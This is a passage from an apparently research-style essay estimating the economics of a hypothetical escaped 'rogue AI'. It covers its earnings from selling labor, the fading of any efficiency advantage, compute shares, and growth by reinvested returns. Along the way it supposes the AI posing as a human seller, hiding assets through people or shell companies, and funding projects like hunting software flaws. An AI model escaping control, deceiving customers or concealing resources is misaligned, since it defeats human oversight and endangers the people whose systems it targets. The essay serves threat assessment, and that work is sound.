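Lawful sellers may also charge a markup permanently. If the price settled at $10 an hour, the AI would continue to earn $150,000 a month.

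The example fixes the number of copies at 100, but the AI could afford to run more. One copy costs $3,000 a month and brings in $22,500 at the original price. If the AI spent all its revenue on new copies, and each found as much work as the first, one copy would become more than 400 in three months. Finding enough customers is much harder. The agents in the OpenLife experiment took about twelve weeks to earn $5, and the 100 copies in the example need sales of $27 million a year, nearly a third of what Freelancer.com handled in 2024. A rogue AI with a good sales operation might therefore earn the $11.3 million, but a typical one would probably earn far less.

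### How long customers pay human rates

Some customers take a long time to switch to AI after it becomes good enough, perhaps because they have contracts with people or don't know what AI can do. Others switch within months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. This is only a hint about how fast paying customers would switch, because mathematicians who use AI haven't necessarily replaced a paid worker with it, and some may have become more willing to admit using it.

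Slow adoption of AI keeps the price of labor up, but this helps a rogue AI less than one might expect. A company that pays people $50 an hour because it distrusts AI wouldn't knowingly hire the rogue AI either. The AI would have to pose as a person, or find customers who are willing to use AI but haven't noticed that they could get it for much less.

The price of AI itself falls fastest just after a new ability appears. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. On average, the cost fell by 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell by 66 percent a quarter at first, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. They suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for an ability no one else offers, until competition and better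 technology bring the price down.

If the price in the example fell by 66 percent a quarter, the rogue AI would stop making a profit after about 5.6 months, having earned about $3.7 million. The price of finished work probably falls more slowly because, as a reader commented under the article, customers also pay for failed attempts, checking, and a person to approve the result. None of these gets cheaper just because it costs less to reach a given test score. Freelance rates on Upwork had changed little by early 2026, which supports the reader's point.

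Lawful sellers also need enough computers to serve every customer. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the number of AI agents the world's chips could run grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster than raw computing power because newer chips are better suited to running AI models than their raw speed suggests.

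Suppose customers want 100 million hours a month of some kind of work at $50 an hour, and lawful AI can supply 10 million of them. If the supply grows 4.6-fold a year, it catches up with demand in about 18 months. If lawful AI starts at only 1 million hours, catching up takes three years. But a shortage of chips would also raise the rogue AI's costs, as rents in 2026 showed. If the compute for an hour of work rose from $5 to $30, the rogue AI would keep $9 an hour instead of $39.

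The shortage could become a glut. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, to estimate chip production, then multiplies the number of chips by the number of agents each could run. It estimates that chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Working nonstop, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The 100 rogue copies would supply at most about two of every million hours.

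It is unclear whether anyone would pay for so much work. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the chips served paying customers at current prices, they would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Revenue at the leading AI developers would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold each year. To sell all of that capacity for $1 trillion, the companies would have to cut prices by roughly 60 to 80 percent. Prices may not fall this far, because the companies could leave chips idle or use them for research, but the gap between potential and projected revenue makes a long period of high prices less likely.

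### When other sellers catch up

Once an open-weight model can do a job, any company with enough chips can offer to do it. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

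Open models may trail closed ones by more than four months on paid work. *How far behind are open models?* compared the two on 17 tests, measuring how long after the first closed model an open one reached each of a series of target scores. The lag was four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Open models probably do better on public tests partly because their developers have trained them on the questions or very similar ones. A client's project is more like a private test, and the analysis suggests that the lag on real work is even longer.

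These estimates are not independent, because the second takes most of its data from Epoch AI. The longer lag may also be exaggerated, because companies that host open models sometimes run them badly, which lowers the models' scores. If the early period lasts four to ten months, in line with these lags, and the price falls steadily, the 100 copies would earn between $3.8 million and $9.4 million.

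Closed models also compete with one another, often on a shorter timescale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on November 9, took the lead with a score of 174 to Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). An AI copied from Astra in September might have been in second place by November.

### Why a rogue AI is rarely first

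A rogue copy of a released model has no head start. Everyone who pays for access to the model can do the same work on the same day, and they already have names, contracts and clients. The developer gets the model earlier and usually has far more compute. The 100 copies in the example cost about $900,000 a quarter to run. Anthropic spent roughly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, about 11,000 times as much, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at about fourfold a year.

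The exception is a model that its developer has not released. AI companies test new models before selling them, and they may keep one for their own use because it is dangerous or more valuable that way. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures how much OpenAI's researchers use the company's coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay. Usage that doubles every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so this pace can't last long, but the growth shows that a developer has a lot of work for its own models. The chips used for this work are not available to customers at the same time, which helps to keep the market price of AI labor high.

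Suppose an AI escapes three months before its developer releases the same model, and prices then take four months to fall. The 100 copies would earn $5.9 million before the release and $3.8 million after, or about $9.6 million in total. This is the best case for early earnings from lawful work, but it would be hard to carry out. A seller whose work no public model could match would attract attention, and the developer would know which abilities to look for. A developer that discovered the escape could also release the model sooner and end the rogue AI's advantage.

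A rogue AI might still be the first to find a profitable use for a model that everyone has. But a very large number of other people and programs would be looking for such opportunities too, and there is no particular reason to expect the rogue AI to find them first. The trader whose AI turned $35 into $2 million, for example, used lawful software.

### An advantage that fades

A rogue AI could start out with more efficient software than its competitors. With the usual handicaps, it would break even only if lawful sellers used at least 1.33 times as much compute per job as it did (see "What a rogue AI would keep from each sale").

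Lawful sellers keep improving their software, however. If the rogue AI cannot improve its own, and the compute that lawful sellers need for a job halves every h months, the AI's profitable period lasts

T = h × log₂(R / 1.33)

where R is the number of times as much compute lawful sellers need at the start. With a twofold advantage and an h of six months, T is about 3.5 months.

| Lawful sellers' compute, relative to the rogue AI's (R) | Rogue AI's margin at the start | Profitable period if requirements halve every 6 months | If they fall threefold a year |
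|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 13% | 1.0 month | 1.3 months |
| 2 times | 50% | 3.5 months | 4.4 months |
| 4 times | 200% | 9.5 months | 12.0 months |
| 10 times | 650% | 17.4 months | 22.0 months |

Even a tenfold advantage lasts less than two years, because each doubling of the advantage adds only one more halving time.

The threefold figure in the last column comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running each model on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Among models that offered the best value for their level of performance, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of better software, they looked only at open-weight models, whose sellers can't charge much of a markup, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining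 fall was about threefold a year, so software accounts for more of the decline than either hardware or competition.

This is a better guide to the fading advantage than the 13-fold fall that Roodman and Bye measured. Their figure includes the effects of cheaper chips, which a rogue AI could rent too, and of any change in sellers' markups.

The same study found that the cost of running the best model available at the time rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the newest models are larger and reason at greater length. A rogue AI could try to stay ahead by moving to harder work, but it would need a newer model and a bigger compute budget. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Alex Tabarrok (2026) writes that new frontier models are more capable than old ones and cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Tabarrok makes the point about open models, but it applies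 equally to an escaped model that never gets an update.

Lawful sellers' markups would make the advantage last much longer. If they kept a gross margin of 85 percent, as Anthropic did on average in early 2026, a rogue AI could use five times as much compute as they do for the same work and still break even. If its software started out as efficient as theirs, it could go almost 14 months without improving it before losing money. This assumes that Anthropic's prices fall at the same rate as its costs, but they might fall faster.

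The rogue AI could also try to improve its own software. If its compute requirement halved every 12 months and its competitors' halved every six, a twofold advantage would last seven months. To keep the advantage permanently, it would have to improve as fast as companies that spend thousands of times as much on compute, and pay for the research out of a shrinking profit.

An easier way to keep up is to download a newer open-weight model and have it do the paid work. The rogue AI would then manage that model, and its own efficiency would matter only for the small part of the work it still did itself. But anyone can download the same model, and if competition among its users set the price, the rogue AI would again lose 25 percent on each job.

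### What savings buy when labor is cheap

Cheap AI labor reduces what a rogue AI can earn but lets it do more with money it already has. At $6 an hour, the $11.3 million from the early period would keep the 100 copies running for about 38 months without any income, so they would no longer have to spend time on clients. If the compute for the same work became ten times cheaper, the money could run 1,000 copies for just as long.

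This matters most when the AI wants something that takes a fixed amount of work. Suppose a project, such as searching for flaws in a widely used program, needs 1.5 million hours of skilled labor. It would cost $75 million at $50 an hour, which is far more than the AI has saved, but $9 million at $6 an hour. Cheap labor therefore makes some dangerous projects affordable even while it prevents the AI from earning more money.

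Cheaper labor helps a rogue AI much less in a contest. If the AI is looking for flaws in software and the software's owners can also buy ten times as much labor for the same money, they can find and fix more of the flaws first. A rogue AI that wanted to buy influence, win an election for an ally or outbid others for land would face the same problem, since its rivals could buy just as much with the same money. In these cases, the AI's power depends on its share of the world's compute, and its income in dollars is a poor measure of that power.

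That share would be tiny. With a 20 percent hiding cost, $11.3 million would rent about 460 H100 chips for a year at $2.35 an hour each. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in one quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so the rogue AI would have about 0.02 percent of that output. With the same hiding cost, the $6.3 billion stolen from Binance would have rented about 13 percent of it for a year.

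A small share of compute could matter more than its size suggests, because lawful owners use nearly all of theirs for purposes other than stopping rogue AIs. If they devoted one chip in 1,000 to defense, the 2 million chips would supply 2,000 defenders, and 460 would not be negligible by comparison. Lawful owners could move many more chips to defense once they took the threat seriously, so a rogue AI would have this advantage only until then.

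### Growing by saving

Once labor earns almost nothing beyond the cost of compute, the remaining way to get richer is to own things and reinvest the return. Suppose capital returns r a year and other owners save a fraction σ of that return, while a rogue AI saves all of it. Each year the AI's wealth grows by a factor of 1 + r and everyone else's by a factor of 1 + σr. While its share is small, the time it takes to double that share is

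doubling time = ln 2 / ln((1 + r) / (1 + σr))

If the annual return r is 30 percent and others save 80 percent of theirs, the AI's wealth grows by 30 percent a year and theirs by 24 percent. The AI's share of total wealth doubles in about 15 years.

At that rate, a rogue AI with a small fortune would own only a small share of the world's capital for a long time. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. If one year of that spending were all the capital in the world, a rogue AI with $11.3 million would own one part in 88,000 and would need more than 140 years to reach 1 percent. With $6.3 billion, it would start at 0.63 percent and reach 1 percent in about ten years.

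The result depends heavily on how much other people save. At the 40 percent return and 18 percent growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations, an owner that reinvested nearly everything would double its share in three or four years. People who expect to become very rich may well spend more of their income. But some other owners would be companies and lawful AI systems that also reinvest nearly everything, and the rogue AI would not gain on them.

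A rogue AI would also have trouble keeping the full return. It cannot easily hold shares or land in its own name, so it would need people or shell companies to own them on its behalf. If they took a fifth of the return, its wealth would grow by 24 percent a year, the same as everyone else's, and its share of total wealth would never increase. A 5 percent chance each year that the authorities seized everything would have about the same effect on its expected wealth. Compute is especially exposed to seizure because so much of it is in one country. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States.

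Over the next few years, saving would not even preserve the AI's share of compute. The world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, largely because investors moved money into it from the rest of the economy. If the AI earned a 30 percent return and a dollar bought 1.5 times as much compute each year, its compute would nearly double annually, but its share would still shrink by a quarter each year. To increase its share during such a boom, the AI would need an income well above the ordinary return on capital, most likely from early sales or theft.
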